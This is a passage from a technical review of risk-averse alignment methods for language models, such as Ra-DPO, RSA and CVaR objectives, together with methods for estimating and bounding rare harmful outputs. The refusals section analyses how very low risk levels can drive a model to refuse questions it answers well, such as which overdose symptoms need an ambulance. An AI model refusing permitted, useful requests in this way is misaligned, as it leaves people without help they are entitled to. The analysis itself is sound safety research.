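| Weight of the added term, γ | – | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper writes α = 0.01 as 0.99. Its experiments compared Ra-DPO with DPO, both versions of TDPO, an offline variant of PPO, and KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses.

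The two main measures were reward accuracy and drift. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. Drift is TDPO's KL term, summed over a response's tokens. On IMDb, Ra-DPO₁ matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy and drifted less. On Anthropic HH, Zhang and colleagues report that Ra-DPO₂ almost always had higher accuracy and less drift than TDPO.

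The accuracy differences are small. In the summary charts, accuracy ranges from about 53% to 59% for Pythia-1.4B and from about 54% to 57.5% for Pythia-2.8B, while guessing would give 50%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Pythia-1.4B experiment with three random seeds at γ = 0.5, they described Ra-DPO₂'s accuracy as comparable to TDPO's but more stable. Ra-DPO₂ still drifted less than TDPO with CVaR and with the mildest entropic setting. The evidence is therefore stronger for less drift at similar accuracy than for higher accuracy.

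Even that result may only reflect a heavier penalty. CVaR is never smaller than the mean of the same values, and at α = 0.01 it can be many times larger, so replacing the mean with CVaR at the same γ increases the penalty for drift. This would also explain why Ra-DPO₂'s advantage in drift was greatest at small γ. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the term stays sensitive at low weights because it accumulates risk over the tokens. They varied γ only threefold, whereas the penalties in the three-token example differ by a factor of 90. Raising TDPO's weight until its drift equals Ra-DPO₂'s, and then comparing accuracy, would show whether emphasizing the tail has any benefit beyond the heavier penalty.

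The last experiment used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, to compare the HH-trained models' responses with those of a November 2023 GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for a preference for longer answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7% ± 0.5 | 52.1% ± 1.8 |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9% ± 0.5 | 53.5% ± 1.8 |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0% ± 0.6 | 51.9% ± 1.8 |
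| TDPO₂ | 52.2% ± 0.5 | 52.2% ± 1.6 |
| PPO (offline) | 51.9% ± 0.5 | 52.1% ± 1.8 |
| KTO | 50.2% ± 0.6 | 51.5% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 44.7% ± 0.4 | 51.1% ± 1.9 |

Ra-DPO₂ leads on the length-controlled measure by more than the stated errors, but the ordinary win rates are too close to show which method is better. The reported win rates above 50% against GPT-4 are hard to believe for models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. The judge appears to have been a 12-billion-parameter open chat model, and a judge that could barely tell good answers from bad ones would also produce rates near 50%.

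### Deviation from the reference model is a different risk

Zhang and colleagues want to keep a model from losing its reference model's reasoning and decision-making abilities during training. This is a reasonable goal, but it differs from making the worst responses less harmful. If the reference model gives dangerous medical advice once in a thousand conversations, a model that stays close to it will probably do so about as often.

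None of the experiments measures severe outputs. Reward accuracy is calculated on existing pairs, without the model generating anything. The win rates average over prompts, so an appalling answer counts no more than one slightly weaker than GPT-4's. The experiments report neither toxicity scores nor the CVaR of rewards. They also leave the intended benefit largely untested, since they include no reasoning benchmark and report average drift instead of the tail that the loss targets.

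Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for tasks such as moderating harmful content and detecting toxicity. For these, they recommend adding risk awareness to a method that treats reward and cost separately.

### RSA: adding a safety objective

Zhang and colleagues followed that recommendation in December 2025 with RSA (risk-aware stepwise alignment). It builds on SACPO, which Wachi, Tran and colleagues introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). SACPO trains a model first on helpfulness preferences, with a method such as DPO, and then on harmlessness preferences. RSA keeps the two steps and adds nested risk measures.

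The loss in RSA's harmlessness step has the same form as Ra-DPO₂'s, with the helpful model as the reference. This step uses data labeled for which response is safer, which is an improvement over training on helpfulness alone. But the risk measure still acts on probability ratios. It penalizes the largest departures from the helpful model, and the loss includes no score for the severity of harm.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs and tested its safety with 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged the responses. The table gives harmlessness Elo scores for the best version of each method.

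| Model | Harmlessness Elo |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1000 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 981 |
| Ra-DPO, helpfulness only | 983 |
| Safe RLHF | 1243 |
| RSA | 1443 |
| SACPO | 1471 |

Ra-DPO's score is nearly the same as DPO's, and neither method made the model safer than it was at the start. This is expected because both trained only on helpfulness, but it confirms that controlling drift doesn't by itself control harm. SACPO, which has no risk measure, scored 28 points higher than RSA. That gap corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons, which is too little to separate the two methods with 83 prompts. However, RSA's most harmless version ranked above SACPO's for helpfulness.

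A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions. The CVaR version of RSA flagged 81% of the unsafe cases and cleared 49% of the safe ones, compared with 83% and 23% for SACPO. This test measures how well a model recognises danger in an existing record, so it doesn't show how bad the model's own worst responses are.

Zhang and colleagues support their claim that RSA suppresses rare, severe responses with box plots of harmlessness scores in eight categories, such as crime and privacy. They point to tighter distributions for RSA than for the baselines, but do not report CVaR. The 83 prompts average about ten per category. With one response per prompt, a failure that occurs once in a hundred responses would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in any one plot.

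## When avoiding the worst responses lowers the average

Risk-averse training doesn't have to lower the average. Suppose the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, the policy can give any distribution of responses to each prompt, and there is no KL penalty. Then the policy with the highest mean reward always gives the best available response to each prompt. No other policy gets a higher reward on any prompt, so it also has the highest CVaR, at every α and for both the pooled and the per-prompt tail.

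In a test on DistilGPT2 without a KL penalty, RePULSe made bad outputs much rarer than ordinary training did, at nearly the same average reward. Making bad outputs rarer is therefore not enough by itself to lower the average much.

### Sources of conflict

One source is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose 95% of users ask harmless questions about medicines and 5% want to poison someone, and a small model can't tell them apart. It can answer everyone frankly or everyone cautiously:

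| Policy | Reward on harmless questions | Reward on dangerous ones | Mean | Pooled CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 3 | −10 | 2.35 | −10 |
| Cautious with everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Able to tell them apart | 3 | 0 | 2.85 | 0 |

The frank policy has the better mean and the cautious one has the better CVaR, but a more capable model could do well on both measures. This kind of conflict should therefore matter less for large models than for the small ones in these experiments, which had 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

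Uncertain rewards create a conflict between the mean and CVaR that a more capable model can't remove. Suppose a painkiller is right for 99% of the people who describe a certain symptom (reward 3) and dangerous for the other 1% (reward −50), and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two groups. Recommending it has a mean reward of 2.47, while asking about other conditions first always gets 2. The recommendation has the higher mean, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is −50, compared with 2 for the question. But the reward and cost models in these experiments give each response a single score. If that score is the average of 2.47, the recommendation looks better than the question by either measure, and CVaR training would encourage it.

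Random environments have the same effect on models that use tools. An agent that changes a database without a backup may save time in 99 cases and destroy data in the hundredth. The maze involved the same choice, because the shortcut through the red cell had a slightly higher average return than the safe path.

Avoiding the worst responses can also lower the average when training is unfinished, because updates that focus on the worst responses do less to improve ordinary ones. Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF's average return per token fell below RLHF's once RA-RLHF began discarding responses, and they attribute this to fewer high-return responses in each batch. If they averaged only the responses that the algorithm kept, the figure would fall even if the policy hadn't changed. The average score from the reward model rose during the same period, so the drop is weak evidence of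 a real loss.

The remaining source is the KL penalty, whose effect depends on whether it lies outside or inside the risk measure.

### A KL penalty outside CVaR

For a single prompt, consider the objective

maximise over π: CVaR(α) of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The variational form turns this into an ordinary RLHF problem. For a fixed threshold η, it replaces CVaR with

η − (1/α) · E[(η − r)₊]

so the policy faces an average again, with −(η − r)₊/α in place of the reward. The best policy for an average reward with a KL penalty is already known from the derivation of DPO. Substituting the new reward gives

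π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( −(η − r(x, y))₊ / (αβ) )

Above η, differences in reward have no effect, so those responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. Below η, each missing point of reward counts 1/α times as much as it would in ordinary RLHF. It remains to choose the η that maximises

η + β · log Σ π₀(y | x) · exp( −(η − r(x, y))₊ / (αβ) )

where the sum runs over all responses.

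Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 1, 2 and −5 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Let β = 2 and α = 0.1. The expression is highest at η = 1, where it equals 0.79.

| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward −5 | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | −5.00 | 0 |
| Best for the mean | 42.9% | 56.6% | 0.43% | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.118 |
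| Best for CVaR | 55.6% | 44.4% | about 10⁻¹²% | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.105 |

The CVaR policy gives up 0.10 points of mean reward by keeping the other two responses in their original ratio of five to four, not by removing the bad one. Both of those responses have rewards at or above the threshold, so making the better one more likely would not improve the CVaR objective.

An objective that weights the mean and CVaR equally recovers most of the drop in the average. In this example, its best policy has a mean of 1.51 and still gives the bad response only about once in 150 million samples.

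The CVaR objective also has a second local optimum at η = 2. The policy there gives the best response 99% of the time, with a mean of 1.99 and a CVaR of 1.92, but its KL divergence is 0.87, more than seven times that of the mean-optimal policy. After the penalty, its objective is only 0.18. Training can still reach this optimum if α starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.1, as in a soft-risk schedule. If the policy converges at each stage, it tracks the optimum at η = 2 throughout. The resulting risk-averse policy has a higher average reward than the RLHF policy because it has moved much further from the reference policy.

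### The smallest possible price

How much average performance must a policy give up to eliminate a rare failure? Zhao and colleagues derive an identity that helps to answer this. If π* is the best policy for ordinary RLHF, the average return of any policy π on a prompt, meaning its mean reward minus its KL penalty, is

average return = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) doesn't depend on π. Each policy's loss is therefore β times its distance from π*.

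Suppose π* gives bad responses with total probability p. The closest policy that never gives them is π* with those responses removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Its KL divergence from π* is −log(1 − p), so the loss in average return is

−β log(1 − p) ≈ βp

In the three-response example, this is less than 0.01 points. It would also be very small in RePULSe's Llama experiment, where β was 2. If π* failed three times in a thousand there, eliminating those failures would lose about 0.006 points on a reward scale that usually runs from −10 to 10.

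Avoiding the worst responses can even raise mean reward. Removing the response with reward −5 from the mean-optimal policy increases the mean from 1.54 to 1.57, but the KL penalty increases by slightly more.

The KL penalty alone therefore can't explain a large drop in average return when training removes a rare failure. If average return drops by half a point, the likely causes are ones developers can address: an objective that ignores differences among good responses, a model that can't distinguish similar prompts, or unfinished training.

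### A KL penalty inside CVaR

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the regularised reward G, which already includes the KL penalty. In theory, this removes the conflict, but it also removes most of the risk aversion.

Under π*, the regularised reward G is the same for every response, so G has no bad tail. In the example, G is 1.30 for all three responses. The bad response has a reward of −5, but it is about 23 times rarer under π* than under the reference policy, so the KL term adds 6.30.

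Ordinary RLHF's best policy, π*, therefore maximises CVaR at every risk level. Any policy's CVaR is at most its mean, and Zhao and colleagues' identity shows that no policy has a mean G above β log Z(x). Both the mean and the CVaR of π* equal this limit. With a pooled tail, the tail of π* consists of the prompts with the lowest β log Z(x). No other policy can have a higher average G on those prompts, so π* is optimal in this case too.

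With an unrestricted policy and complete training, α should therefore make no difference to a risk-conditioned model. But Liu and colleagues found that a higher α lowered the scores of the worst fifth of responses. Limited training, shared parameters, or the inconsistencies in their scores could explain this. The argument that α should make no difference also applies to RA-RLHF if it ranks responses by G, but not if it ranks them by the reward model's score alone.

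If a developer wants α to control how harmful the worst responses are, they should apply the risk measure to the reward or cost alone and apply the KL penalty separately, as RAD and RePULSe do.

### Penalising severe outputs in the reward

One objection to CVaR training is that a developer could give severe outputs lower rewards without changing the RLHF algorithm. The closed-form policy partly supports this objection, because for a given prompt CVaR training has the same solution as RLHF with a reshaped reward.

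The crudest version subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that scores below some threshold. In the three-response example, subtracting 10 from rewards below 0 makes the bad response 148 times less likely relative to the others. Another version subtracts ω · exp(−br), where r is the reward. This penalty is negligible for good responses and grows quickly for bad ones. At ω = 0.1 and b = 1, it is 0.04 for a reward of 1 and 14.8 for a reward of −5.

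| Objective | Frequency of the bad response | Mean of the original reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 234 | 1.54 | 0.118 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1.44 | 0.105 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 1 in 150 million | 1.51 | 0.113 |
| Mean, with a fixed penalty of 10 | 1 in 35,000 | 1.57 | 0.136 |
| Mean, with an exponential penalty | 1 in 380,000 | 1.57 | 0.138 |

Both penalties give a higher mean than CVaR because they leave the policy an incentive to choose the better of the two good responses. They don't make the bad response as rare as CVaR does, but a larger penalty would. With β = 2, each additional 4.6 points of penalty makes the bad response ten times rarer.

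Unlike a fixed penalty, per-prompt CVaR adjusts its threshold to each prompt's scores. This is useful because a fixed cutoff of 0 makes sense only if 0 means the same thing for every prompt, which preference data don't guarantee. But the CVaR threshold also keeps moving during training, since there is always a worst tenth of responses. Once the harmful responses are gone, training continues against the dullest harmless ones. Where scores have an absolute meaning, as in Dai and colleagues' cost model, which sets the boundary between safe and harmful at 0, a fixed penalty looks like the better choice for safety.

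Exponential penalties have been part of risk-sensitive decision theory since at least 1972, and Zhao and colleagues used them as a baseline for RePULSe. These penalties are sensitive to errors in the reward model. With the settings above, a score of −10 incurs an extra penalty of about 2,200, so one harmless response that the reward model badly misjudges could dominate a batch.

They also weaken as training succeeds. The gradient of the average penalty is

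∇E[exp(−br)] = E[exp(−br)] · E_σ[∇ log π(y | x)]

where σ is RePULSe's target distribution with βₛ = b. The first factor shrinks as bad responses become rare, and the push against them shrinks with it. RePULSe leaves this factor out, so it pushes equally hard throughout training. This may partly explain why it did better than the exponential penalty where bad outputs were rarest.

OpenAI adopted a graded penalty for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe training that judges the safety of the model's answer instead of deciding from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, and more serious violations of OpenAI's policies get lower safety scores. For example, suppose a user asks a chemistry question that could serve a good or a bad purpose:

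| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

A model that could only comply or refuse would miss the best response. Yuan and colleagues report that the method made GPT-5 more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe. Risk-averse training is meant to achieve the same result, but this method optimises an average.

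However, if both scores lie between 0 and 1, their product can't fall below 0, so the most catastrophic response scores only 0.2 less than the bare refusal in the example. Training on the average then gives little weight to a catastrophe that happens once in a million responses. Reshaping the reward also doesn't make examples of such responses less rare, so a developer might still want to search for them as RePULSe does.

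### What the methods gained and lost

The table summarises the main results for each method. Ra-DPO's risk measure applies to changes in token probabilities, so its risk levels aren't comparable with those of the other methods.

| Method | Whose tail | Risk level α | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF | Pooled | 0.4 on IMDB, 0.2 on Jigsaw | Scores on hard prompts 0.27 to 0.72 points above RLHF's | Perplexity of 47.4 on IMDB, against 44.3 for RLHF |
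| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Per-prompt | Adjustable, trained from 0.1 to 0.9 | One model nearly matches several RA-RLHF models | Unknown, with no separate test of helpfulness |
| RAD, CVaR version | Pooled | 0.1 | 97% safe responses, against 93% for Safe RLHF | Higher average cost and fewer wins on helpfulness than Safe RLHF |
| RePULSe | Per-prompt | No cutoff | Fewer bad outputs at a similar average return | About twice the computation per update |
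| Ra-DPO | Next tokens at each position | 0.01 to 0.05 | Less drift than TDPO at similar accuracy | No clear loss, but no test of harmful outputs |

Only RAD's CVaR version shows a clear loss on the measures a user would care about. The theory helps explain this loss, because the CVaR version has no incentive to make responses outside the worst tenth safer. Chittepu and colleagues found that the exponential and power versions, which also give weight to those responses, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and nearly as safe as the CVaR version. So most of the safety gain didn't require any loss of helpfulness, as the half-and-half objective in the three-response example would suggest. The evidence for this is modest because each version was run with only three seeds.

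Liu and colleagues argue that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied in casual conversation and creative writing, but caution has little downside for the sentiment, toxicity and harm scores in their experiments.

### When a risk-averse model has the higher average

RA-RLHF had a higher average reward than RLHF in the two experiments that compared them on all prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues also sorted the prompts by difficulty and found that RA-RLHF did better across the whole range, with the largest advantage on the hardest prompts.

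Zhao and colleagues' identity limits the possible explanations, because no policy can have a higher average return than π* at a given β. So if a risk-averse model beats an RLHF model on return, the RLHF model hasn't reached its optimum. Training on low scores may get closer to that optimum in the same number of updates. If a model already answers 80% of prompts about as well as it can, those prompts add mostly noise to the gradient, and training on the other 20% speeds up learning. More training or a better learning rate might have a similar benefit.

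A policy can raise its mean reward by moving further from the reference policy. In the three-response example, halving β from 2 to 1 in ordinary RLHF raises the mean from 1.54 to 1.68 and cuts the frequency of the bad response from 1 in 234 to about 1 in 6,400, but it also raises the KL divergence from 0.118 to 0.222. A researcher who compared only rewards might think a better algorithm produced the second policy, when only β changed.

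RA-RLHF's results fit either explanation. For example, in a test of its settings, Chaudhary and colleagues started shrinking the batch after the first iteration instead of the thirtieth, and average reward on IMDB rose from 1.57 to 1.62 and perplexity from 46.34 to 47.03.

Zhao and colleagues compare average return at the same β, which accounts for how far each model has moved from the reference model. This comparison slightly favours ordinary RLHF once training has converged, because return is exactly what RLHF maximises. A risk-averse method that matches RLHF on return and produces fewer bad outputs has therefore passed a fairly demanding test.

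### Refusals

A model can avoid nearly all harmful responses by refusing to answer. How attractive this is depends on α.

Suppose a helpful answer to some prompt has a reward of 3, a refusal has a reward of 0, and an attempt to answer goes badly wrong with probability f, for a reward of −20. On average, answering is better than refusing if

3(1 − f) − 20f > 0

which means a failure rate below 3/23, or 13%. For the per-prompt CVaR, the worst share α contains all the failures as long as f is less than α, and answering is better only if

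[3(α − f) − 20f] / α > 0

which means a failure rate below 3α/23. That is 1.3% at α = 0.1 and 0.13% at α = 0.01. Making α ten times smaller makes the tolerable failure rate ten times smaller as well, so a very risk-averse model would refuse a question that it answers well 99.8% of the time.

Selecting the worst responses across all prompts together, rather than for each prompt separately, puts less pressure on the model to refuse ordinary questions, as long as the worst responses come from more dangerous prompts. If the model learns to respond safely to those prompts, responses to ordinary questions will be among the worst, and the pressure to refuse them will return.

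How much a refusal lowers the average also depends on the reward it receives. Liu and colleagues' harm task scores only harm, so refusing lowers the score little, and a model could score high while refusing many requests unnecessarily. The film reviews and web comments avoid this problem because a model that continues a text has nothing to refuse, but they also can't be used to test whether a risk-averse chatbot would refuse too often.

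RAD and Safe RLHF offer some protection by scoring helpfulness separately. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the CVaR version's lower helpfulness may be acceptable in medical or legal settings. That is plausible when a doctor or lawyer can answer the question the next day. But someone who asks which overdose symptoms need an ambulance can come to harm if the model declines to answer. The cost model scores only the text of the response, so it would rate the refusal as safe, and the harm would not appear in the tail.

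The prompts in this comparison also come from a safety dataset, so the results don't show how often RAD refuses everyday requests. The most useful additional test would count refusals at several risk levels on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a computer process?" If the refusal rate rises steeply as α falls, much of the apparent improvement in the tail may come from refusals.

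### Tail weighting for better reasoning

Researchers who train models to solve mathematics and programming problems also use risk measures, but usually to raise the average. Rewards for these problems are often pass-or-fail, and the standard algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. If all the answers fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO-trained models also tend to settle too early on a narrow range of solutions.

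*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with an objective that weights regions of the reward distribution differently and emphasizes hard questions. It also scores questions in bundles, which avoids the zero gradient that CVaR often has with pass-or-fail rewards. For example, if 30% of answers fail and each bundle has five questions, scores range from 0 to 5 and the threshold for the worst tenth is 2, so bundles that score 0 or 1 contribute to the gradient. Ren and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO, both on the first attempt and when the model has several attempts. Tail weighting improves the average here because ordinary training had stopped short of what the model could achieve.

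Others use the opposite attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiang, Huang and colleagues train with a risk-seeking objective that lies between the mean reward and the maximum. The entropic version of such an objective is

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λR)]

with λ greater than 0. It changes the signs in entropic risk, so high rewards dominate instead of low ones. Jiang and colleagues report that their method solves more problems when the model has several attempts, with equal or better accuracy on a single attempt.

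RiskPO's risk aversion and the risk-seeking objective both emphasise hard questions, which would explain why both help with the same task. RiskPO's bundles mix questions, and the lowest-scoring bundles tend to contain the hardest ones. The risk-seeking objective works within each question. At λ = 2, raising the success rate by one percentage point counts about seven times as much on a question the model almost never solves as on one it almost always solves. Applying entropic risk aversion to each question reverses the ratio, so training concentrates on removing the last few failures from questions the model has nearly mastered.

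Reversing that ratio is reasonable when an automatic checker can pick out the one correct proof among many attempts, because the failed attempts do no harm. But a chatbot's user normally sees only one response, and if it contains dangerous advice, it doesn't help that the model might have written an excellent response instead.

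## Measuring rare failures and trusting the scores

A developer who has trained a model against its worst responses still needs to know how often the model fails and how badly. A test can be wrong because it includes too few responses for a rare failure to appear, or because the model that scores the responses misjudges them.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

If failures occur independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out the same rate would take about 47,000 tests.

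The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of responses. A developer could collect 30,000 responses from 30,000 prompts, or from 300 prompts with 100 responses each. If one prompt in 10,000 always draws a harmful answer, the set of 30,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing such a prompt, while the set of 300 has only a 3% chance. Repeated sampling helps to measure how often the model fails on a particular prompt, which a single response can't show.

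Estimates of CVaR have the same weakness. With 5,000 test responses, CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average cost of the worst 50. Suppose the worst 1% of responses normally have an average cost of 5, but one response in 10,000 has a cost of 105. These rare failures raise the true CVaR by 1 point. A test of 5,000 responses has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate then misses the increase. Each one that does appear adds 2 points to the estimate.

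### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether other methods could do better than direct sampling at estimating how often a small language model, with one, two or four layers, would rank a given token as its top choice on random inputs. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only about 65,000.

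Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to make the model produce the token, then reweights the results to correct for that bias. One version changes the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

Another approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations. It splits each sampled activation into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a token appears only when both parts have unusual values, and each part has an unusual value once in 10,000 samples. If the parts are independent, the token's probability is one in 100 million. The original samples contain about six or seven unusual values of each part, which is enough to estimate that probability without observing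 the token, but the estimate is biased if the parts aren't independent.

The table gives the average loss over eight kinds of input. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitting a normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
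| Recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to estimating about 11 times too high on every token, or nearly 4 times too low. The reported losses also somewhat understate the error, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have.

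Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and propose a loss that doesn't need it. They find that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs triggers them, while recombining activations tends to overestimate their probability.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it could split a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the algorithm keeps the activations closest to triggering the token, copies them and varies the copies. It samples from a fitted distribution of activations, so its estimates depend on how well that distribution matches the real one. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer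 models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its errors are mostly overestimates, which are preferable to underestimates in a safety test.

All these experiments concern a single output token, but dangerous advice is many tokens long. Importance sampling also has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which is as hard as finding an attack.

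### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study complete chat models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however small, that the model produces a particular harmful output. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

Their formula assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. These represent the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000, so the exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. (The actual method fits a line to all ten values.)

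Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, including some with only 100 test prompts, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the prompts.

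Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses responses that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

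Small risks on individual prompts can add up to a high overall risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test prompts, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method seems useful for comparing a risk-averse model with an ordinary one, because it can detect a difference before either model fails in a test. But it extrapolates from ten prompts, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

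### Guarantees for a trained model

Some methods aim for a guarantee instead of an estimate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest, and then calculates

upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m

from m responses to the prompts it set aside. Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

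A model can pass this test even if a small share of its responses are very bad. The policy from the earlier example has a cost of −1 on 99% of responses and +50 on the other 1%. Its average cost is −0.49 and its standard deviation is 5.07. With 4,000 test responses, the bound would be about −0.39, so the policy would pass comfortably if the limit were 0.

The training step is stricter because it requires the average plus K standard deviations to stay below the limit. With batches of 128 and a final test of 4,000 responses, K would be about 0.5, and the same policy would score about +2 and fail. HC-RLHF may therefore discourage rare failures during training even though its guarantee covers only the average.

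In 30 repeated runs on a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. Thirty trials without a failure put an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, which barely supports the promised maximum of 10%. The runs also resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. In a separate test with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five average-cost limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

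However, the limit itself has no clear meaning because Chittepu and colleagues trained HC-RLHF's cost model only on rankings, which don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale.

Certifiable Safe RLHF, by Pandit and colleagues, replaces Safe RLHF's adjustable price on harm with a fixed penalty:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − d, 0)

where d is the limit on average cost. If rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof is short. Exceeding the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty larger than any possible reward, whereas a policy within the limit scores at least 0.

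This guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which neural network training may not reach. It also covers only the average cost. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment instead of calculating it from R. At λ = 30 their cost model rated every response as safe, but many responses became less helpful.

They also offer a guarantee for individual responses. The model writes several candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting λ times any cost above d. If at least one candidate has a cost of d or less, the chosen one has a cost of at most d + ε. But the guarantee applies to the cost model's score, which may be wrong.

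Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead limit the CVaR of human ratings. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and finds a safe cutoff for a machine-generated score:

1. Generate several responses to each of a set of prompts, and have people rate how harmful they are.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the responses whose machine score is below it, and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
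3. Calculate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which the result, at that cutoff and every lower one, stays within the target.

After release, the system generates responses until one scores below the cutoff. If a quarter of the responses to a prompt qualify, this takes four attempts on average. An inaccurate machine score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the system reject more good responses.

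Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 6,000 of them to choose the cutoff. The method met its targets at α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. However, they used a toxicity classifier's scores in place of human ratings, and they produced the machine scores with deliberately biased versions of the same classifier.

The method would need far more ratings to measure rarer failures. With 6,000 prompts, the simplest version that holds for a finite sample assigns the worst possible rating to about the worst 1.75% of outcomes. At α = 0.01, its upper bound would therefore be the worst possible rating, regardless of the data. Avoiding this would take more than 18,000 prompts, and people would have to rate several responses to each. Chen and colleagues' preferred version has a tighter margin, but it relies on a large-sample approximation, and at α = 0.01 only 60 of the 6,000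 prompts would be in the tail.

### When users send different prompts

Most of these results assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantee may fail if the prompts change, and Chittepu and colleagues make the same assumption for HC-RLHF. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such a change.

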